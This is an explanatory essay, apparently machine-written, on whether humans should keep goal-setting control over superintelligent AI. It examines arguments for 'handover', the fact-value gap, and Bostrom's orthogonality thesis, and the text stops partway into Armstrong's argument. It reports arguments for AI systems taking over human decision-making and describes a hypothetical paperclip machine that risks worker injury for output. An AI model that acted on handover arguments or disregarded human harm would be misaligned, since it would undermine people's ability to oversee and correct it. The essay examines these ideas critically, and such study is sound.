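# Do Meaning and Purpose Give Humans a Reason to Keep Control? Intelligence, Values and the Fact-Value Gap

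## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that leaders of the biggest AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 over whether humanity should hand some of its decision-making to superintelligent machines. A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If such a machine existed and made better decisions than any person or parliament, there would be an obvious case for letting it decide. People already let doctors choose doses and engineers choose the thickness of beams because these experts know more.

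Many people think humans should keep choosing the goals, however clever the machine is. Some fear that the machine will have bad aims. Others worry that, even if its aims are good, human lives may lose some of their meaning if something else decides what people should strive for. Meaning here is roughly whatever makes a life significant or worth living in a way that pleasure alone does not capture. Whether that possible loss is a good reason to keep control is a question in moral philosophy. It depends on two older questions: whether intelligence makes anyone good, and what gives anyone the right to decide for others.

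"Handover" means letting AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, including decisions about which goals to pursue. It need not involve a coup. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) compares it to the way each generation takes over from the last without anybody ordering the transfer. On this account, it could also happen through ordinary politics, if states gave AIs political rights and AIs then outnumbered humans.

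### The argument for handover

One common argument runs as follows.

1. Machines will be more intelligent than people.
2. Greater intelligence brings better values.
3. Whoever has better values and judgement should decide.
4. So machines should decide.

Step 1 is a forecast. According to Mills, recent breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced insiders that superintelligence is close. The philosophical questions are about what follows if they are right, so it makes sense to grant the forecast and examine the remaining steps.

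Step 2 is a claim about what minds are like, while step 3 is a claim about authority that no amount of evidence about minds will establish, so a person can reject either one and keep the other. Someone who rejects step 2 thinks that a brilliant machine might be immoral. She would refuse to put such a machine in charge, but could gladly hand over control to one that was both brilliant and good. Someone who rejects step 3 might agree that the machine is wiser and kinder than any human being and still say that it has no right to run his country, as he would say of a wise and kind foreign king. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues along these lines in a post covered by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He says that even if rule by a central authority were more efficient, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

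Refuting one step does not show that the conclusion is false, because another argument may support it. Bentham's Bulldog defends handover without relying on step 2, arguing that AIs could be more virtuous than people because their makers build them with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution shaped humans without moral aims. Intelligence is a separate reason to expect AIs to be competent. This argument is better than the four-step one because it does not assume that intelligence produces goodness. But it still needs something like step 3, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that on a number of plausible views, it matters how good a society's decisions are but not who makes them. Few people, for example, object to keeping children from voting. Anyone who wants humans to stay in charge even of a well-meaning machine therefore has to argue against step 3.

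Step 2 also depends on what "intelligence" means. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, quote a definition common in computer science, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition doesn't address which goals are worth achieving, so a swindler who prospers wherever he goes counts as quite intelligent. Intelligence in this sense can be called instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding effective means to any given goals. If the word means this, step 2 needs an argument. A well-known claim on the other side is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that in principle an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was.

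One could pick a richer definition of intelligence. Gabriel and Ghazavi say the instrumental definition is only one of a family, and in everyday speech people sometimes hesitate to call someone intelligent who has wasted their life on something worthless. If intelligence includes wisdom about what to aim at, step 2 becomes nearly trivial, but step 1 becomes harder to support, because proving hard theorems shows that a machine can reach a goal and is little evidence that it chooses goals wisely. The argument looks strongest when its defender commits the fallacy of equivocation by using the narrow meaning in step 1 and the rich meaning in step 2.

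The mathematician Norbert Wiener had the narrow meaning in mind when he gave a warning in 1960 that Gabriel and Ghazavi repeat. He wrote that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot interfere with, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The warning would have little point if people could rely on a capable enough machine to notice a bad purpose and replace it with a better one.

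### Goals, and three levels of control

A person books a flight to get to Lisbon for a holiday, which she wants because she thinks it will make her happy. If someone asks what she wants happiness for, she will probably have no answer and see no need for one. Happiness is then a final goal, something she pursues for its own sake. The flight, Lisbon and the holiday are instrumental goals, which she pursues because they help with a further goal. One can usually tell the two kinds apart because a person drops an instrumental goal when it stops helping. If the airline goes on strike, for example, she will take the train and still pursue happiness.

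The example is adapted from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which calls final goals "terminal". The paper also notes that people disagree about which goals are final. For a hedonist it may be happiness, while someone who puts duty first may say that the highest good is to act as the moral law requires. In step 2, a machine's values are best understood as its final goals and the weight it gives to each. Skill at choosing instrumental goals is already part of instrumental intelligence, so nobody disputes that a more intelligent machine would be better at choosing them.

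Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set and get goals", meaning the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain but that are not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise, even though the sun rises every day as people would like, because it would rise anyway. The definition is useful because it separates setting goals from achieving them. Most discussion of losing control to AI concerns machines that disobey, which threatens people's ability to achieve their goals. Handover concerns the ability to set goals, which people could lose while still getting much of what they want.

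The same authors rank goals from operational to tactical to strategic, with what they call ideals, which answer the big "why" questions, at the top. Three levels, adapted from theirs, are enough to sort most cases. At the lowest level, an agent does a task, as when an AI books the flight to Lisbon that a traveller picked. At the middle level, it chooses the means, as when the traveller says she wants a rest and the AI picks Lisbon. At the top level, it sets the ends, as when the AI decides that she should care less about rest and more about learning Portuguese, and arranges her year accordingly.

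The levels apply to public decisions too. A city might let an AI run its buses to a timetable that officials wrote. It might tell the AI to shorten journeys for the poorest districts and let it choose the routes. Or it might let the AI decide whether short journeys matter more than quiet streets or money for libraries. Only the third option gives up goal-setting control, the power to decide which ends people and their institutions pursue.

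The popular analogy with self-driving cars supports giving machines tasks and means, but not handover. Mills reports that supporters of handing over decisions argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for humans to drive far less. That may be right, but the passenger still chooses where to go, while the car chooses the lane and the speed. To support handover, the analogy would need a car that also chose the destination, along with evidence that it chose well. It is hard to say what that evidence would be. Researchers can judge safety by counting crashes because everyone agrees that crashes are bad, but there is no such agreement about destinations.

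Means and ends are not fully separate, because whoever chooses the means also settles many small questions of value. An AI that designs bus routes, for example, has to weigh minutes saved against noise near people's homes, and an instruction to shorten journeys does not specify how much noise is too much. Gabriel and Ghazavi mention a similar worry from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who suggested that people with powerful tools are tempted to fit their ends to the means available. A society could therefore lose some control over setting its goals without anyone proposing it.

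Chin and colleagues add two qualifications. First, setting a goal includes being able to drop it and set another, so a generation that permanently fixed humanity's ends would lose control of them, even if it had chosen them freely. Second, control always belongs to particular people, so the claim that people should decide doesn't settle which people. If a few owners of AI companies set humanity's ends, humans would still have the power to set them, but nearly all humans would have no say.

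### Moral facts and moral motives

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants, so a society in which everyone approved of slavery would be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses a looser definition, which requires only that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of them are true. Some accounts also require that these facts be independent of human thought.

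Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation, or some reason, to do it. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, by Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, gives the example of a woman who judges that eating meat is wrong. The version about motivation implies that she must feel some motivation to avoid it. The version about reasons implies only that she has a reason to avoid it, and she may be too depressed or weak-willed to feel any motivation.

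Together, the two views give step 2 its most natural defence. If there are moral truths to find, a more intelligent inquirer should find more of them, and if finding one brings some motivation, the inquirer will be at least somewhat inclined to act on it. Without realism, it is unclear what would make the machine's values more correct than ours, although they might still be better informed or more consistent. And if the motivational kind of internalism is false, a machine could know all of ethics without being moved to act on it. The weaker kind, about reasons, does not solve this problem, because a reason that does not motivate the machine will not change what it does.

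Human experience makes internalism look more secure than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) starts from the everyday observation that people's moral judgements typically motivate them, at least to some degree. That is enough for dealing with other people, but a conclusion about machines, which may be built quite unlike humans, requires that moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them. Even a successful defence of step 2 along these lines would not support step 3, because an agent could know what is right and want to do it without having the authority to decide for others.

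### Reasons that depend on distrust, and reasons that do not

Some reasons for keeping human control over AI depend on distrust of the AI, and others would remain even if it were trusted. Similarly, one passenger in a self-driving car might keep his hands on the wheel because the car could crash, while another drives because he likes driving. Better software would remove only the first passenger's reason. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to imagine that a machine has good values and better judgement than any human, and that everybody has excellent evidence of both. Any reason for human control that no longer applies in that case depends on distrust.

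The danger of misalignment, where an AI's goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it, is clearly a reason for control that depends on distrust of the AI. Bentham's Bulldog takes this danger seriously but says that it "isn't an in-principle objection" to handover, since in 500 years or so people will either know whether they have solved the problem or be dead. The danger that a company or government will build an AI to serve its own narrow interests also depends on distrust, but of the AI's owners. These reasons could be overwhelming now and for a long time to come, but they only support delaying handover.

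Amodei's post, quoted at length in thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, contains reasons of both kinds. He urges caution in using AI for alignment research because "we may not be able to trust the work", a reason that lapses as trust grows. He also says that people should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that they may prefer to do some things themselves, even where AI does them better, to stay engaged in what matters to them. These two reasons don't lapse as trust grows. But the point about engagement, as it stands, may support only the lower levels of control, because a person can be absorbed in work towards an end that somebody else chose, as many employees and soldiers have been. Someone arguing that meaning gives people a reason to keep control over setting goals has to explain why choosing the end matters, as well as working towards it.

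Sometimes a single fact supports both kinds of reason. Chin and colleagues count the decay of human decision-making skills after long reliance on AI as one way people lose control. Someone might object to this decay because people could need those skills again if the machines failed. Someone might also think that people who can no longer decide anything have lost something, even if the machines never fail.

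Even if human control is valuable only as a means, people could still have a reason to keep it once they no longer distrust machines. That depends on what control is a means to. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value. If participation is valuable only because it leads to good decisions, it stops mattering once machines make better ones. But if a life gets part of its meaning from the person's having chosen what to live for, then human control is a means to that meaning, and no machine's decision could replace it, however good.

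A reason to keep control that would remain even if we trusted AI completely might still not be decisive. Philosophers call a reason pro tanto when it counts for something but other reasons can outweigh it. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go, for example, but a child's broken arm outweighs it. Bentham's Bulldog makes this point against people who value human participation in high-stakes decisions, arguing that AI might decide so much better than we do that handing over control would be worth the loss of human participation. Someone who defends human control by appeal to meaning therefore has to say how much that meaning matters compared with what people would lose by making worse decisions.

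## Can facts alone settle what ought to be done?

A nurse knows that a patient is in pain, that morphine would relieve it and that the patient has asked for some. She concludes that she ought to give it. Nearly everyone would agree, but her conclusion seems to rest on more than those three facts, perhaps also on the principle that nurses ought to relieve pain when patients ask them to. The fact-value gap is the claim that no set of purely factual statements entails a conclusion about what is good or ought to be done. If the claim is false, someone could work out what to aim at by learning enough facts and reasoning carefully, but if it is true, they would need something besides facts and logic.

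### Hume's complaint

The usual source for the gap is a paragraph in *Of Morals*, the third book of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume remarks that writers on morality reason for a while about God or human affairs and then, without comment, switch from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be. He wants them to explain how they can deduce the second kind of claim from the first, since the two seem to him "entirely different".

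The philosopher Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads this as a point about logic. Logicians of the time, including Hume's own professor at Edinburgh, taught that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that is not already in its premises. On that view, a valid argument with no "ought" in its premises cannot have one in its conclusion. Hume needed the point because his opponents thought people could prove moral truths like theorems in geometry. He had already argued that moral principles are not self-evident, but they might still have followed from self-evident truths of some other kind.

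Earlier in the same chapter, Hume argues separately that moral distinctions cannot come from reason, because moral beliefs move people to act and reason alone never does. This argument depends on a claim about human psychology, so someone who thinks that reason can move people by itself should reject it, but she can still agree that no "ought" follows from an "is". Hume also says that if you examine a wilful murder, you will find passions, motives and thoughts but no fact that is the vice, until you notice your own feeling of disapproval. That is a claim about what vice is, and one can accept the logical point about "is" and "ought" without it.

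A conclusion can follow from facts by logic alone or with the help of definitions. "Fritz has no wife" does not follow from "Fritz is a bachelor" by logic alone. As Pigden points out, an argument of the same form would lead from "Obama is a Democrat" to "Obama has no trousers". The inference about Fritz also needs the definition of "bachelor". One might therefore hold that moral conclusions never follow from facts by logic alone (the logical gap), or make the stronger claim that they don't follow even with the help of definitions (the definitional gap). Pigden argues that Hume believed only in the logical gap. Hume defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and with that definition, facts about people's feelings would yield conclusions about virtue.

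### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore gave the best-known argument for the definitional gap, the open question argument, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose someone proposes that "good" means "pleasant". The argument then runs as follows.

1. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be the same as asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant.
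2. Nobody who understands the words needs to ask whether a pleasant thing is pleasant.
3. Someone who understands the words perfectly well can still wonder whether a pleasant thing, such as gloating over a rival's bad luck, is good.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".

Moore also tries the test on a cleverer definition, that good things are the ones we desire to desire. A heavy drinker, for example, may desire whisky but wish that he desired water. Moore argues that we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. He allows that what people desire to desire might always be good. But we can understand someone doubting this, and we could not if the two expressions had the same meaning. He concludes that "good" stands for something simple that nobody can define. The only other possibility he sees is that the word means nothing, which he rejects because everyone understands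 the question "Is this good?"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out the main objections to Moore's open-question argument. Moore tests definitions one at a time, so he may never have tried the right one. A correct definition can also be surprising. If people can use a word without fully knowing what it means, their feeling that a question is open is weak evidence that it is. Moore's defenders answer that people who accept a surprising definition eventually see it as a definition, and that this does not happen with "good". Even a convinced hedonist can see that others might dispute "only pleasure is good".

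An influential objection since the 1970s is that "Is water H2O?" was once an open question too. For centuries, people who knew no chemistry understood the word "water" and could have doubted that water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, but it was still H2O. Two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property, so goodness might be pleasantness, or some other natural property, even though "good" does not mean "pleasant".

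Derek Parfit replied that the word "water" leaves a blank for chemists to fill. It means roughly whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which turned out to be its being H2O. "Good" does not seem to contain such a blank. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made a related point with an imaginary planet. If a different liquid filled its lakes and the inhabitants called it "water", they would not be disagreeing with us. But if a different property guided their use of "good", and they called things good that we call bad, they would seem to disagree with us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have reached no consensus on who is right.

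Even if the objection succeeds, the definitional gap remains. Logic and the meaning of "water" are not enough to infer "the glass contains water" from "the glass contains H2O". The inference also needs the premise that water is H2O, which chemists had to discover. Likewise, if goodness is pleasantness, someone has to establish this before facts about pleasure can settle what is good. The objection does threaten the idea that moral facts must be different in kind from the facts scientists study.

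### Prior's dilemma

In 1960 the New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior showed that even the logical gap between facts and values does not hold in its simplest form. Pigden (2025) works through one of Prior's examples in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's 2023 book of the same name. "A or B" follows logically from "A", so the premise that tea-drinking is common in England entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

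If this either-or statement is moral, then a moral statement has just followed from a fact about tea. If it is factual, we can combine it with another factual premise, that tea-drinking is not common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral statement. Either way, a valid argument leads from factual premises to a moral conclusion. It doesn't matter that some of the premises are false, because the gap is a claim about which conclusions follow from which premises.

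The example still feels like a trick. Someone who infers the either-or statement from English drinking habits has learned nothing about how to treat New Zealanders. Pigden explains that the inference doesn't depend on the moral words in its conclusion, since it would be just as valid if it ended "or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs".

Nor can anyone join the two arguments together. The first supports the either-or statement only because tea-drinking is common, and the second requires that it isn't. Maitzen (1998), in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, reports Toomas Karmo's related general claim that no valid argument with true, non-ethical premises has an ethical conclusion. This is reassuring, but a statement of the gap that also covered arguments with false premises would be better.

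### Russell's proof

Gillian Russell (2022), in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, explains why we give up too much if we put either-or statements in a third class, neither factual nor moral, and say only that moral statements never follow from factual ones. To get from the absence of tea-drinking to a duty to shoot people, we would have to add a premise such as "if tea-drinking is not common, then all New Zealanders ought to be shot". We would naturally call this premise moral, yet it is logically equivalent to the either-or statement.

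Her solution is to sort statements by whether they could go from true to false if the moral standards changed and everything else stayed the same, rather than by whether they contain words like "ought".

To make this precise, she uses a logic with a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, one of which is the actual world. Some are "superb" worlds, where everything is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that p" is true if p holds in every superb world. We can change the standards by picking a different set of superb worlds, without altering what happens in any world. A statement is normative if such a change could turn it from true to false, and descriptive otherwise. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is descriptive, because changing the standards does not affect how much tea people drink. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" is normative, because it becomes false once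 we count a world with some unshot New Zealanders as superb.

Russell then proves that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless, whenever the premises are true, the conclusion stays true under every change of standards. Suppose this exception does not apply. Then there is a case where the premises are true and some change of standards makes the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they stay true after the change. The premises are then true while the conclusion is false, so they do not entail it.

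Prior's first argument falls under the exception. If tea-drinking is common, the either-or statement is true whatever the standards are, so it gives no guidance about whom to shoot. His second argument uses the either-or statement as a premise, and that premise is not descriptive. If tea-drinking is not common, the statement is true only if the standards require the shooting, so changing the standards can make it false.

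The exception also covers an awkward case that George Mavrodes raised in 1964. Many philosophers believe that "ought" implies "can", so that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. It follows that if a swimmer cannot reach a drowning child, she has no duty to reach him. A factual premise then entails a conclusion about duty, and Russell accepts the inference. If no possible world contains the rescue, no choice of superb worlds can make it a duty. Facts can therefore rule out some duties, but when different standards give different answers, facts and logic don't determine which standard to use.

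The theorem is only as convincing as its way of sorting statements. Russell's logic treats a sentence such as "Jones promised to pay" as a fact that stays true whatever the standards. Anyone who thinks promising is partly a moral notion will object that this leaves out the important connection between promising and obligation. Russell's proof establishes the logical gap, but the definitional gap needs a separate defence.

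### Promises and duels

The most famous attempt to cross the fact-value gap is *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (Searle, 1964), which starts with words a man spoke and uses the meaning of "promise" to derive a duty.

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
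5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle adds premises to connect the steps and says that none of them is moral. Step 2 relies on a fact about English, which is that saying these words in the right conditions counts as promising. It also relies on those conditions having been met, which means, for example, that Jones was speaking seriously and not acting in a play. Step 3 follows because promising is by definition taking on an obligation. The last two moves need the premise that other things are equal, since something might cancel or override the obligation.

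James and Judith Thomson objected to this last premise. To know that other things are equal, we have to know that Jones has no more pressing obligation, and that looks like moral knowledge. Searle's answer was to move the phrase into the conclusion, so that the argument shows only that Jones ought to pay if other things are equal. Pigden agrees that a conditional conclusion can still be a real moral claim. For example, a law-abiding citizen makes one by saying that we ought to obey whatever the sovereign commands.

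R. M. Hare's objection is stronger. He argues that promising is an institution with rules, rather like a game, so Jones's words imply only that he ought to pay according to the rules of promising. That leaves open whether he morally ought to do what the rules require. Searle replies that this confuses two questions. People can ask from outside the institution whether to have it at all, but inside it, asking whether one ought to keep promises is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides.

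William Godwin, a radical philosopher of the 1790s, understood what a promise is but denied that it creates a duty. He argued that you should do an act if it is right and not do it if it is wrong, whether or not you promised to.

Pigden strengthens the objection with the example of a real duel. The Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to bring in Popery. He declined to apologise, so Wellington challenged him. The gentlemen's code now obliged Winchilsea to apologise or fight. An argument like Searle's would conclude that he ought to have done one or the other. But many people at the time thought duelling barbaric, and they could reject that conclusion without misunderstanding what a challenge was.

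Searle's later defence was that obligations require consent, and Winchilsea had not consented. Pigden answers that people have often recognised obligations they never agreed to, such as the duties subjects thought they owed a king.

Pigden's test for a definitional truth is that nobody can deny it without misunderstanding the words or the practice behind them. A defender of Searle might object to this test, which is close to Moore's and shares its weakness, since a competent speaker can deny a definition that he has not thought through. But the duel is a problem for Searle even without the test. If his form of argument worked, any custom with rules could create moral duties, however bad the custom was. To avoid this, we have to add a moral premise, that promising deserves our obedience and duelling does not.

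### From ends to means

Max Black's 1964 paper *The Gap Between "Is" and "Should"* gives an example in which a "should" seems to follow from facts. Bobby Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik, and the only way to do it is to move his queen, so Fischer should move his queen. By the same reasoning, a burglar who wants a necklace and can get it only by breaking a window should break the window. If "should" means only that breaking it will serve his purpose, the conclusion follows, but it is just another fact about means and ends. If "should" means that he has good enough reason to break it, the conclusion can be false while both premises are true, because he ought to go home instead. The title of a 1966 reply to Black, *The Gap Between Good Strategy and Right Action*, describes this difference.

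Rationality plausibly requires people to take the means to their ends or give up the ends. But this requirement is itself a norm, and it leaves open whether the burglar should break the window or stop wanting the necklace. People can use Black's argument to choose instrumental goals that serve the final goals they already have, but not to choose the final goals themselves.

### Natural norms

Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), looked for standards in how living things live. An oak with shallow roots is defective because oaks need deep roots to stay upright, and a wolf that eats its share without joining the hunt is defective because wolves hunt in packs. These judgements do not depend on anybody's feelings or choices. Foot argued that moral judgements about people have the same structure. People cannot get much of what they need unless they can rely on each other's word, so a person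 who breaks promises whenever it suits him has a defect. This improves on Searle's account by explaining why promising is different from duelling. People need some way of binding themselves to one another, but they can live well without duels.

It is hard to say which facts about human life set the standard. Suppose biologists found that people who distrusted strangers left more descendants. Few of us would conclude that distrust is a virtue. Foot would not either, because she denied that human good is simply survival and reproduction. She thought, for instance, that a person who chooses not to have children need not be defective. That seems right, but then someone has to decide which parts of human life count as living well, and this appears to require judging which parts are worth having.

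It is also unclear why people should care about being good specimens of their kind. The grower of a bonsai oak, for example, has no reason to regret its shallow roots. Foot answered that acting on good reasons is part of human goodness, so it makes no sense to ask for a further reason to be good. This may satisfy a reader who already accepts her account of good reasons, but it does not derive that account from facts a sceptic would grant.

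### Cruelty

Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), questioned whether we can sort statements into factual and evaluative ones. Philosophers call words like "cruel", "brave" and "rude" thick terms because they describe and evaluate at the same time. A historian who writes that Nero was cruel is both describing him and criticising him. Hare thought we could separate these into a factual core, such as causing suffering, and an attitude of disapproval.

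Putnam argued that nobody can state the core meaning of "cruel" without using the word or a synonym. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not usually cruel, while someone who sets out to ruin a talented young person may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. To know which new cases the word covers, you have to understand the point of criticising someone as cruel.

The word "cruel" very probably mixes description with evaluation, so there are fewer purely factual statements than one might think, and much of history and biography would not qualify. But this does not show that we can derive values from facts alone. If "Nero was cruel" already contains an evaluation, then someone who infers from it that Nero behaved badly started with a value. If the statement is purely factual, the inference needs another premise, because people can know what a thick term covers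 and reject the criticism in it, as many do with "blasphemous" and "unchaste". Putnam was arguing against the belief that facts and values never mix, and a person can give up that belief and still hold that values don't follow logically from facts alone.

### Why the gap does not refute moral realism

The logical gap holds if we state it as carefully as Russell does. The definitional gap is less certain, because Moore's argument does not prove that every possible definition fails. Still, none of these attempts to close it has succeeded.

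Some philosophers have gone further and concluded that moral judgements express attitudes and cannot be true or false, a view called non-cognitivism. Pigden points out that Russell's theorem does not support this view, because she proves similar results about other subjects in the same way. With similar exceptions, claims about the future do not follow from claims about the past and present, and claims about all cases do not follow from claims about particular ones. Nobody takes this to show that "all ravens are black" is neither true nor false. Similarly, a result parallel to Pigden's own earlier proof of the logical gap is that no substantial conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that do not mention them, and this gives no reason to doubt that hedgehogs exist.

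So a moral realist can accept the gap, as Moore did. He believed in moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and he thought people know the basic ones without inferring them from anything else. He called this knowledge intuitive, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not think intuition infallible. Realists who are uneasy about intuition can instead test general principles against judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems less credible. Or they can argue that goodness is identical to some natural property, as water is to H2O, if they can answer Parfit. Each method needs its own defence, but the gap does not rule any of them out, because none claims to deduce moral truths from purely factual premises.

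Even a very tight connection between facts and values would not remove the logical gap between them. Many philosophers think that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, and that the non-moral facts about an act therefore determine whether it is wrong. As Pigden says, a statement linking those facts to wrongness would not be a truth of logic. Someone could know all the non-moral facts, make no logical mistakes and still not know that the act was wrong.

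Two people could also agree on every non-moral fact and still disagree about what to do. If realism is true, at least one of them is mistaken, but they may not be able to tell which one from logic and the facts they share. Few real disagreements are only about values, though. If the nurse learns that her patient is allergic to morphine, she will change her mind about what she ought to do without changing her principles.

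## What does it mean to say that intelligence and final goals are independent?

Nick Bostrom argues that highly intelligent minds need not all end up with good aims. This goes beyond the claim that nobody can deduce values from facts, because such minds might still come to share good aims for some other reason. His most famous example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is that the universe contain as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces the example to a paper Bostrom wrote in 2003. Such a machine might learn metallurgy, trade shares and charm its suppliers, but only as a means to more paperclips.

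Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The axes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, and his orthogonality thesis is that more or less every point on the graph represents a possible agent. By intelligence he means roughly what we have called instrumental intelligence.

"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. We can say a system has a goal only if the goal affects its decisions, and that may take some intelligence. And a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" also limits the claim. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be very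 hard in practice.

Bostrom's main reason for believing the thesis is that people judge all minds by a tiny sample. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian, seem extremely different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of minds that could exist. He borrows another example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, which wrongly assumes that a giant insect would be attracted to the same women as the human artist.

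An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, but an AI need not care about any of these. Bostrom says we can easily conceive of an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

This is a good reason not to expect human motives in a machine. It is weaker evidence that the strange machines are possible, because people sometimes think they can conceive of things that turn out to be contradictory. Someone who hasn't seen the proof that there is no largest prime number may think he can conceive of one. Describing how a mind could combine great intelligence with any goal would be more convincing.

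### One planner, two sets of values

The usual theory of instrumental rationality provides such a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where the weights are the probabilities that the act will lead to them. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

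EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, V(*o*) is how much the agent values that outcome, and Σ means summing over all outcomes. The agent picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose a machine runs a paperclip factory and has to choose a speed for the day. At normal speed, the factory will certainly make 10 crates of paperclips and nobody will get hurt. At full speed, there is a 70% chance of 20 crates and no injuries, and a 30% chance of an accident that badly injures a worker and stops production before any crate is full. One version of the machine values each crate at 1 and doesn't value anything else. The other also values each crate at 1 but subtracts 100 for an injury.

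| Action | Expected value if only crates count | Expected value if an injury also costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 10 | 10 |
| Full speed | 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14 | 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−100) = −16 |
| Choice | Full speed | Normal speed |

The two versions both predict a 30% risk to the worker and make the same calculations, but they make opposite choices. Even with better forecasts and more time to think, the version that counts only crates would give no weight to the injury itself. It would slow down if the risk of an accident rose above 50%, but only because accidents stop production.

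Tarsney points out that an agent can maximise expected utility with any ranking of final outcomes, but he adds that it is a substantial assumption that an agent will maximise expected utility at all. The factory machine keeps its forecasts and values in separate places, and some minds may not. The example therefore shows that one kind of mind can combine good planning with very different goals, but it leaves open whether every kind can.

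### Beliefs that motivate

Someone might object that if moral realism and motivational internalism are both true, a machine that learned enough would acquire moral beliefs that made it want what is right. Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate without desire would defeat this objection. That view is controversial, but Bostrom gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

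First, a strong enough desire might outweigh whatever motivation the belief brings. The factory machine might believe that endangering workers is wrong, be somewhat inclined to slow down, and still run at full speed because it wants paperclips more. Second, a very intelligent system might still lack the motivating beliefs. The machine could be brilliant at engineering and never come to believe that endangering workers is wrong. Third, someone might build a system that steers the world towards a goal but has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

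The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) assesses these replies. A committed moral realist will probably reject the first, arguing that true moral beliefs would override other desires. The second is harder to defeat, because Bostrom can accept that a superintelligence would have many true beliefs, as long as it could lack the moral ones. The post describes the third as hard to imagine but does not rule it out.

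Bostrom also argues that the thesis is compatible with moral realism. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because either way the man could be excellent at getting what he wants, for instance by persuading dentists to see him on Tuesdays.

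Similarly, there might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but understanding them fully might require some ability besides instrumental intelligence. A machine without that ability could be very good at planning and still not be motivated by them.

This defence works partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, replies to those who prefer a richer definition that the choice of definition does not change what a machine can do. A machine that can enclose a star in solar collectors is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent.

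### Armstrong's three steps

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tries to support the thesis without settling any of these disputes about morality. He first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. Others are too complicated to use, such as a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He sets these aside and argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any of the remaining goals.

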